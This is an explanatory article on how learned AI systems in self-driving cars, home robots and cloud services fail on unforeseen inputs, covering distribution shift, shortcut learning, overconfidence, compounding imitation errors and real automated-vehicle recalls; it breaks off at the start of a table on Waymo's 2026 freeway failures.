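# Robustness of AI systems to unforeseen inputs in automated vehicles, home robots and cloud services

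## What counts as an unforeseen input, and what is robustness to it?

In artificial intelligence, robustness is a system's ability to stay safe and useful in conditions that its designers and its data did not cover. It matters most for systems that learn their behaviour from examples and then act with little supervision, such as self-driving cars, home robots and the automated services inside large data centres. Such a system can perform very well on all inputs that resemble its examples and still fail on inputs that don't.

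The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, lists the Onewheel among the new objects that automated cars have to cope with. It is an electric board with one fat wheel in the middle, on which the rider balances sideways. The widely used driving dataset nuScenes shows why a car's object detector might have no category for it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Few-Shot 3D Object Detection of LiDAR Point Cloud for Autonomous Driving*, counted 27,701 cars in its 15 hours of driving, but only 24 examples of "personal mobility" (skateboards, Segways and scooters with a standing rider) and two ambulances. The standard detection task built on nuScenes drops both rare classes and merges the dataset's 34 police officers into "pedestrian".

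A detector trained for that task can assign one of ten categories. It would probably label a Onewheel rider a pedestrian, since most of the laser-scanner points come from the person and few from the board. That label is understandable, but it would be dangerous if the software that predicts movement then used a walking pace and the car pulled out in front of someone approaching much faster.

### How inputs depart from the training data

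A system's training distribution is the range of situations in the data it learned from and how often each one occurs there. Developers commonly assume that the inputs a system meets in use will come from the same distribution. This is usually called the closed-world assumption (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*). Learning theory offers guarantees only when the training and test distributions are equal (Dietterich, 2017, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*). A score of 95% on held-out test images is therefore an estimate of how the system will perform on more images of the same kind.

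If x is an input, such as a camera image, and y is the right answer, such as "cyclist", then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how likely each answer is to be right given the input. A distribution shift is a change in p(x), p(y|x) or both.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night receives images of the same cars and people in worse light, but a cyclist in the dark is still a cyclist. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learned to recognise dogs from photographs and then has to recognise drawings of them. The shift can occur even if the outside world stays the same. The causes Hodge and colleagues list include a camera that starts to blur, a sensor mount that loosens and vibrates, and a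 software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system works in Fahrenheit.

The Onewheel poses a different problem because it belongs to a novel class, a category for which the system has no label. Dietterich's group at Oregon State University trained a classifier to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 groups, and it reached an accuracy of about 90%. They then considered using it on real net samples, which also contain leaves, twigs and species from outside the 54 groups. Training had divided all possible images among those groups, so the classifier had to label a picture of a twig as an insect, sometimes with high confidence. Making it better at telling the 54 groups apart would not have prevented this error.

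In other cases the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes, which is called concept shift. If a city bans right turns on red, its junctions look the same as before, but a turn that a car learned to make there is now illegal. Engineers often call the change "drift" when it is gradual, as when a volume of web requests that signalled trouble one year may be normal the next. Concept shift is hard to detect because no single input looks strange.

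The last group is rare combinations of familiar things. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give the example of a person on a cat, which is much less common in training images than a cat on a person. Collecting every combination is impractical. If k features of a scene can each take n values, there are n^k combinations, so ten features with ten values each give ten billion. Uselis and colleagues prove that, under standard training and some idealised conditions, a model that handles all the unseen combinations must represent a scene as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept, at right angles to one another. The large vision models they measured only partly have this structure, and those with more of it did better on unseen combinations. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent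 evidence that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, can also struggle to combine skills they have already learned.

Real cases can combine these kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues classify an American car imported to Britain as covariate shift because the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. But the correct side of the road also differs, which changes the right answer. The terms are also less settled than the ideas. Hodge and colleagues call a new class label shift, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls it concept shift, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* calls it feature shift, another name for covariate shift. Many other writers use "label shift" only for a change in the proportions of known classes, as when a car moves from a quiet suburb to a district full of cyclists. Because these uses conflict, "novel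 class" is the safer term for a new class.

It also matters whether an input falls outside what a system's makers planned for or outside what its model has learned. The makers of an automated vehicle define an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may drive itself. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, so keeping the car in Europe avoids the problem. But the model may still miss European signs, which lie inside the ODD. It may never have learned a sign that appears in only a handful of training images, or it may miss a sign because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

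Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has measured how rare unusual events are in ordinary driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched logs covering 6,391,012 miles for events such as furniture or animals on the road, odd vehicles and difficult construction zones. An automatic search using hand-written rules and a multimodal language model picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 searched. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles, and a fleet that drives a million miles a week would cover about 300. Engineers use the term "long tail" for this pattern, in which many kinds of event are each rare but common when taken together.

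The figure probably leaves out the strangest events. Apart from one group people selected by hand, the search used criteria written in advance, so an event nobody had thought to describe could easily have stayed in the other 99.9%.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Much of the field's vocabulary for this problem comes from two presidential addresses to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, Horvitz (2008) borrowed the term "open world" from logic, where it means that a statement can be true whether or not any observer knows it. Horvitz extended the term to systems that allow for gaps in their overall understanding of the world, and argued that such gaps are normal for a fairly simple reasoner in a complex universe.

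Dietterich's address, given in 2016 and published the following year, divided the gaps in a system's knowledge into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertainties that the system's model represents, such as a 30% chance, estimated by a car's software, that the person at the kerb will step out. Unknown unknowns are the parts of the world that the model leaves out. A system can hedge sensibly between outcomes that its model includes, but it gives no weight to an outcome the model omits, however accurate its calculations. On Dietterich's account, AI research up to about 1984 dealt with fully specified worlds such as chess. From around 1980, researchers learned to handle known unknowns with probability theory, first in applications like medical diagnosis. A third period, concerned with unknown unknowns, was just beginning when he spoke.

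Dietterich gave two reasons against trying to list everything an AI system might encounter. The first is the long-standing qualification problem, which is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. A car engine needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but there must also be no potato in the tailpipe, and a list that includes the potato will still omit some other obstruction. The related ramification problem is that nobody can list all of an action's consequences. The second reason is statistical. As a rough rule, error grows with the complexity of a model and shrinks with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount of data.

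Time has been kinder to the first argument than to the second. Foundation models, which developers train on very broad data before adapting them to particular tasks, have made enormous amounts of data routine. Dietterich's 2024 talk takes account of this with a picture of four spaces:

- The task space holds what the system needs in order to do its job.
- The modelled space holds whatever its categories and features can represent.
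- The known space holds what its designers know about.
- The possible space holds everything else that could happen, and presumably has no limit.

In a narrow system, the modelled space covers only what the task requires. The insect classifier learned the features that separate its 54 groups, but its task didn't require it to learn the features that identify a twig. Dietterich argues that a foundation model's modelled space covers nearly all of the known space, although what the model has learned "may be unreliable". A Onewheel could still be novel to such a model, but the model should have the features to distinguish it from everything familiar.

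The picture helps show which surprises more data could remove. Designers know about Onewheels, so more data could fix a detector that lacks them. Dietterich also lists Covid-19 as a novelty, because it appeared in chest X-rays. It was outside everyone's known space before the first cases, and no archive of older X-rays could have included it. Novelty can also arise within the machine, as when a flat tyre or a loss of power steering changes how a car responds to its own commands. Conventional safety engineering lists the known hazards and sets a margin around each, so unlisted hazards have no margin.

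### Robustness without the right answer

If no list can be complete, robustness cannot mean getting every case right. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, adopts a common definition from an international standard, in which a robust system maintains its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". More importantly here, NIST adds that the system should also minimise potential harm to people in an unexpected setting. The document, which NIST is now revising, describes a resilient system as one that can "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. In his undated slides, *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich says a system should remain "safe and successful" despite errors in its models, failed sensors and changes in the world.

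A car that encounters a Onewheel can meet all of these requirements without identifying the board. It has to detect that something solid is approaching, estimate its speed, and leave room for it.

"Safe" and "successful" do conflict, though. A car that halted for every unfamiliar object would harm few people directly but would be useless as transport. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), an interview, contrasts a driver who sees a newspaper blowing across the road and sensibly drives on with a system that may not know what it is looking at. Dietterich generally advises taking energy out of the system, which for a car usually means slowing down. But on an icy road with traffic close behind, hard braking may cause a crash. So a test of robustness has to count needless stops as well as collisions.

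Deliberate attacks are a separate subject. NIST treats security as a separate characteristic, including under it inputs crafted to fool a model, the poisoning of training data and the theft of models. Dietterich counts resistance to cyberattack as one aspect of robustness, but lists it apart from robustness to unmodelled parts of the world. The important difference is that the rarity of a failure gives some protection against accidents but almost none against an attacker. If one input in ten million causes a failure, it will occur by accident about once in ten million tries, but an attacker who discovers it can send it every time.

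### Cars, homes and cloud services

How much an unforeseen input matters depends on what a system can do just after receiving it, and this differs a good deal between automated vehicles, home robots and cloud services. The comparison below describes typical cases, and each has exceptions.

| | Automated vehicle | Home robot | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Often a second or two at speed | Usually longer, since most chores can wait; very little if an object is slipping or a child is in reach | Software may act in milliseconds; people need minutes or hours to find the cause |
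| Is stopping safe? | Often, but not on ice, in fast traffic or in the path of a fire engine | Usually, unless the robot is holding something hot or heavy, or needs power to stay upright | It injures nobody directly, but customers lose the service, and some of them may be hospitals |
| Can the operator restrict the conditions? | Yes, by road, weather and speed | Partly: the maker can limit the tasks, but not the furniture, pets or visitors | Partly: the provider can check its own changes and reject malformed requests, but cannot choose what customers send |
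| Who can help? | Remote staff, passengers, police | Someone in the home, or a remote operator | Engineers on call |
| Does one failure repeat? | Across every car with the same software, as each meets the trigger | Across every robot with the same software, though homes vary | Often at once, for all customers who share the failing part |

People can help less when a system acts faster than they can respond. Dietterich's address gave the example of automated share trading, where software acts too fast for anyone to check each trade and has already magnified swings in the market. Similarly, a cloud service's automation may repeat the same wrong response many thousands of times before an engineer reads the first alert. Unlike a car in traffic, a home robot that freezes in front of an unfamiliar cupboard can often wait for its owner.

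All of these machines differ from people most in how they repeat mistakes. If one human driver misreads a police officer's hand signal, the next may well read it correctly, but cars that run identical software are likely to misread it in the same way. Dietterich raised the same worry about military robots, where a flaw copied across a whole force could be devastating. An event too rare for any one driver to worry about can therefore become a regular problem for a fleet, and in a cloud service a single malformed file may reach every customer before anyone has seen it cause a failure.

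## Why do learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs?

A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers so that the function gives good answers on the training examples. Its answers to other inputs depend on how it happens to extend beyond those examples.

### Training constrains a model only where there is data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a toy task in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort these pictures equally well by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the pictures showed that people wanted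 it to use shape. It used location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between location and shape.

Learning theory has a formula for how bad this can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier with two possible answers that learns from one distribution and then has to work on another. They proved that

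error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The distance d depends on how often two models disagree on the old data and how often they disagree on the new data. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of models that the training method can choose from, is ½d. For example, two models that separate pedestrians from cyclists might disagree on 1% of daytime images and 41% of night-time images, a gap of 0.40. Because the two models agree on almost all daytime images, daytime data is little help in choosing the one that works at night.

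The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two kinds of data that any single model in the family can achieve. If the best model errs on 1% of daytime images and 2% of night-time ones, λ is 0.03. A large λ means that no model in the family handles both settings well, perhaps because the right answers differ between them.

Suppose that a trained model is wrong on 2% of daytime images and that no pair of models has a gap wider than 0.40. The bound on its night-time error is then 0.02 + 0.40 + 0.03, or 45%. This is a weak guarantee, since a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. The full theorem also adds a term for estimating d from limited samples.

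The numbers can be worse in practice. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on classifiers that judge whether a product review is positive, using clothing reviews as the new data. The distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was by itself well above one half. They did not present the results as estimates of the true error, but the theory correctly predicted that classifiers trained on more distant kinds of product would make more errors.

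The bound is loose partly because d is a worst case over all pairs of models. A very flexible family, such as large neural networks, probably contains two models that agree on nearly all the old inputs and disagree on nearly all the new ones, and the formula then allows any error rate. Also, nobody can calculate λ without labelled examples of the new data, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough such examples would not need to rely on the old data. They could reasonably assume that λ was tiny for reviews, because "excellent" is praise for both a book and a coat, but that assumption is harder to justify for unforeseen events.

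The bound is also less useful for rare events because it concerns average error. If one input in a million belongs to a novel class and the rest are familiar, ½d can't exceed one in a million. The formula can therefore give a low error bound for a car that misjudges every Onewheel it encounters.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues use the word shortcut for a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails under other conditions. The location rule for stars and moons is an example. A well-documented case comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and kept Indiana University's images for testing.

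They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUROC was 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals that supplied its training data and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so the source of an X-ray was strong evidence about the likely diagnosis. A rule that ranked images only by hospital scored 0.861. Networks can easily learn to recognize the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from both sites. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a metal token on the scan could reveal the hospital.

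The pneumonia network scored much lower within each hospital (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH), where this clue is useless. Its score in Indiana was no lower than these. The fall from 0.931 therefore seems to be due more to losing a clue that had inflated the combined score than to becoming worse at detecting pneumonia.

To test this explanation, the team resampled the training data to vary how common pneumonia was at each of the two training hospitals. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When it was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network scored higher on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, and the researchers could not identify every other difference between the hospitals. Still, the resampling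 results are stronger evidence for the explanation than a drop in score alone would be.

A shortcut needs a correlation in the training data between something that matters and something that doesn't. For a robot, these might be the task and the camera angle. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, worked out how strong the correlation is when a developer merges two datasets that share no tasks and no camera angles. On a scale where 0 means that the angle carries no information about the task and 1 means that it gives the task away, the answer is

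4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and angles within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the correlation is perfect. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the correlation falls to one third.

The formula assumes that tasks and camera angles vary independently within each dataset. In one simulation that violated this assumption, Xing and colleagues raised the number of angles from two to ten but tied each angle to a single task. A small vision-language-action (VLA) model trained on this more varied data failed every test on new pairings of task and angle.

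Machines that learn by copying people are prone to a shortcut called causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a driving model whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of human driving, the light is an almost perfect guide to whether the driver is braking, so the model learns to brake only when the light is on. When the model drives by itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so nothing prompts it to brake. If the developers mask the dashboard, the model has to use the road ahead.

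Ordinary testing can miss this error because the recordings set aside for testing contain the same light. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) discusses driving models that received the car's recent path as an extra input. These models predicted the human driver's actions in test recordings better than models without that input, but they drove much worse.

### Confidence far from the data

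Classifiers usually score each class and convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This can give one class a very high probability even when the input is nothing like the training data, so a model's confidence does not reliably fall on unfamiliar inputs.

Consider a classifier with two classes, pedestrian and cyclist, that uses only an object's speed x in metres per second. Its training data contains pedestrians moving at about 1.5 and cyclists at about 5, and it has learned to give the pedestrian class a score of 3 − x and the cyclist class a score of x − 3. The softmax probability of "cyclist" is

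e^(x − 3) / (e^(x − 3) + e^(3 − x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 3)))

The predicted probability that an object is a cyclist is 50% at 3 metres per second and 1/(1 + e^(−4)), or 98.2%, at 5. For a motorcycle travelling at 20, four times the speed of a typical cyclist in the data, it is 1/(1 + e^(−34)), which leaves about two chances in a million billion that the object is not a cyclist. The probabilities of the two classes must add up to 1, so the model cannot output "neither". Because confidence here depends on the distance from the dividing line at 3 metres per second, it keeps growing as objects get further from anything in the training data.

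Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of neural networks becomes highly confident on inputs far from the training data. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters an outer region and stays there, and the gap between the top score and the rest then grows steadily with α. Under a very mild condition on the network, the confidence therefore approaches 100% for almost any starting input. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help because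 the gap still grows without limit.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real images, and found that it fell on unfamiliar ones, but by much less than it should have. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles averaged 95% confidence on test images from those classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of them, and 83% on random noise.

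Training the network to spread its probabilities evenly on noise partly corrected this. Average confidence on house numbers dropped to 26%, but it stayed at 76% on photographs from a related set of 100 everyday categories. The correction helped least with inputs that resembled the training data, as a Onewheel rider resembles a pedestrian. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* summarizes the general point as "uncertain is not unknown". A system that rejects only inputs for which it has low confidence will still accept some unfamiliar ones, so researchers have developed other scores for detecting them.

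### Errors that compound

Unlike an image classifier, a machine that acts affects its own future inputs, so one mistake can lead to others. If a self-driving car trained on human driving drifts slightly towards the edge of its lane, its camera shows a view that careful drivers rarely produced, so its training data contains few examples of how to steer back. The car is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in that data.

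Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how fast such errors can build up in imitation learning, where a machine learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by copying an expert. Let ε be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert encountered, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If each step can cost at most 1, then

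cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

For a task of T = 100 steps with an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the expected number of extra failures can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10. If errors didn't compound, it would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Making the task ten times as long raises the upper bound a hundredfold, to 1,000 failures, or one at every step.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains informally why the bound on loss grows with the square of the task's length. The explanation assumes that the policy can never recover from its first mistake. With a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, the policy has about a 9.5% chance of making at least one in a 100-step task. When a first mistake occurs, it ruins about 51 steps on average, so the expected loss is about 4.9 steps. This is roughly half the bound, but nearly 50 times the expected loss if errors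 didn't compound.

Many mistakes are recoverable, though. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) confirm that the extra cost does grow with T² in some problems, but they also give a gentler bound of uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 2, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.2. For this bound, however, ε has to be the error rate in situations that the policy itself brings about. To collect data from those situations, their method, DAgger, lets the learned policy act and records what the expert would have done in each one. It then retrains the policy on everything collected so far. The method is demanding because the expert has to keep labelling new situations.

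How fast errors grow also depends on the type of action. When a system chooses from a fixed list, as a language model does with words, theorists have shown that errors compound no worse than polynomially with the length of the task, and that a suitable training objective can sometimes remove the compounding. Errors can grow faster when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and joint movements do. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that this happens even in some naturally stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away quickly. In these systems, a smooth policy without randomness that learns only from demonstrations makes errors in use that become exponentially larger than its errors on the expert's data as the task gets longer.

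Learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs because the demonstrations they learn from don't fully show how the system being controlled responds to commands. Two different systems can look alike in the data, and corrections that steady one may destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands at all did worse than the learned policies at first but better than all of them in the end.

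Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways around their result. One is action chunking, in which a policy carries out a short sequence of actions before taking in new observations, so it has fewer chances to react to its own errors. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, also did better in their simulations. Plain copying can do better too if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports large gains from chunking and from deliberately varied demonstrations. However, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in error.

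### What has changed in large models

Early robustness benchmarks mostly tested poor image quality. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, degraded ordinary photographs in 15 ways, including blur, noise and artificial snow. Robot benchmarks now also change where things are. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLA models on simulated household tasks while changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of these models completed.

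| Model | No change | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Different lighting | Different background | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, main camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with wrist camera | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 |

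Vision-language-action (VLA) models have become much less sensitive to lighting and background since OpenVLA, the oldest of these models. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a loss of only 0.8 percentage points from changed lighting for a newer model, π0.5. Broad training on images and text from the internet has probably helped. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) credits it with making VLA models much better at handling new objects, scenes and instructions.

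Some of the improvement under new lighting comes from an extra camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less than the main camera's. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the hand and keeps a close view of the object. But the benchmark changes the viewpoint of only the main camera, so the wrist view can hide how badly a model copes with the change. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore removes the wrist view from its tests.

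Changes in geometry remain a serious weakness. None of the ten models completed much more than half its tasks when the arm started in a new pose. Errors compound in the same situation, when a machine has to act from a state that its demonstrations lack. The 2026 model w²VLA, from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, performed almost as well with new backgrounds or noisy images, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. The rate also fell by 21 points when the objects moved. The test had given the model their correct positions, so it failed because its movements didn't adapt to them.

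Models also still rely on shortcuts. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instructions had surprisingly little effect on some models. They then gave OpenVLA-OFT no instructions at all, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed, presumably because the scene alone revealed the task. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" and made similar swaps in other tasks, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

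Xing and colleagues produced the same fault in a real robot arm. They trained π0 on one task filmed from one angle and a second task filmed from another, then swapped the angles. The model succeeded in 20% of trials, and often carried out the task it had seen from that angle in training. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised success to 75% and removed the shortcut. This result is encouraging, but the researchers had built the shortcut themselves and could not say which shortcuts models learn from large public datasets.

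*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) describes causal confusion as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. Its examples include driving models that stay stopped because stationary cars in the data usually stayed stationary, and vision-language-action (VLA) models that respond to the camera angle instead of the instruction. Apart from asking the expert for more help, as DAgger does, researchers have needed a separate fix for each case, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case.

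## What has surprised automated vehicles on the road?

When a company that runs driverless cars in the United States decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must file a public report with the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. The law calls the remedy a recall, but the operator can usually fix the problem by changing the software or restricting where the cars may drive, without taking them to a workshop.

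These reports are the companies' own accounts. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on school buses, floods and freeway works, so its explanations come from its descriptions of the defect and the remedy. Waymo also supplies most of the detailed cases, largely because it runs by far the biggest driverless fleet in the country, so its cars meet more unusual situations. Its record is therefore little help in judging whether other companies' cars are any more robust.

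A car can fail to recognise a situation, or recognise it but give more weight to something else, such as a second hazard. It can also recognise a situation but have no suitable response. These faults need different remedies. For example, better perception won't help a car that detects a flood but drives into it anyway.

### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

In the first known case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did.

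The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 miles per hour the car was then roughly 110 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in well under half that distance. But the software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, switched between those two labels several times, and ended with "bicycle". Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane, although those positions showed that she was walking across the road.

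The design also made no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and the car began to slow with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and it relied on the person behind the wheel, who had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

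This was mainly a failure of recognition, although the scene contained no new kind of object. People and bicycles are both common, but a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road far from a crosswalk is rare. If the system had kept its record of Herzberg's movement each time it changed her label, it could have braked for an object moving into its path even without identifying it.

Recognition can also fail because the view is poor. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The cars that crashed were using Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which a human driver has to supervise. NHTSA was examining whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond properly. A failure to do so would be a case of covariate shift. Opening an investigation does not establish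 fault, and the supervising driver also had a chance to react in each crash.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses but then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These features had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was impeding the school bus or another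 priority vehicle, and it moved the car forward to clear the way.

The cars had recognised the buses, but a mistaken prediction triggered a normally sensible yielding rule, which took priority over the duty to stay stopped. The rule was old, but the input it received from another part of the same software had changed. The streets looked the same as before, and a stopped bus with its arm out was nothing new. Testing the rule with the old predictor would probably have shown no fault.

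The first event that Waymo later traced to this behaviour was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event by monitoring its cars. On the same day, according to GovTech, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus. A media report about the Atlanta event led the regulator to open an investigation in October (GovTech; Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the mechanism that month while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

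Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for its vehicles passing stopped school buses, and of no collisions. GovTech mentions a letter in which the Austin school district in Texas reported 19 such cases and asked the company to suspend driving at common pick-up times. The two counts may not cover the same period or the same fault.

In its defence, Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors for detecting people remained fully working while a car was passing a bus. Waymo's safety board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The sensors reduce the danger, but the law requires drivers to wait partly because a child can step out from behind a bus, where none of the car's sensors has a clear view until very late.

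Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record reports in *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix ...* that the inquiry began on 6 November 2026 and covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA stated that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said that all its cars had the new software.

Most of the incidents came after the correction, but that is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and the inquiry began about 50 weeks later. Even if the correction had cut weekly incidents by four fifths, slightly more than half would still have come after it, assuming a constant fleet size and no school holidays. The count does show that the update did not end the behaviour. Either the original mechanism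 survived in some form, or cars can pass a school bus for reasons the update did not address.

An automated vehicle can also crash because it wrongly predicts what another driver will do. In May 2025, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported such a crash to NHTSA and recalled the software in 270 vehicles. An empty Zoox robotaxi was travelling along a road in Las Vegas when another car approached from a driveway. The software predicted that the car would pull out in front of the robotaxi, so it slowed the robotaxi and steered it to the right. The driver stopped at the side of the road instead, and the robotaxi could not brake in time. The software had detected the car correctly, so better object labels alone would not have helped.

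### Freeway works and the California ban

Waymo's longest run of similar failures happened on freeways in 2026. The first half of the chronology below comes from the company's filing on construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The second half comes from the later recall report, 26E086, as cited in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

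| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
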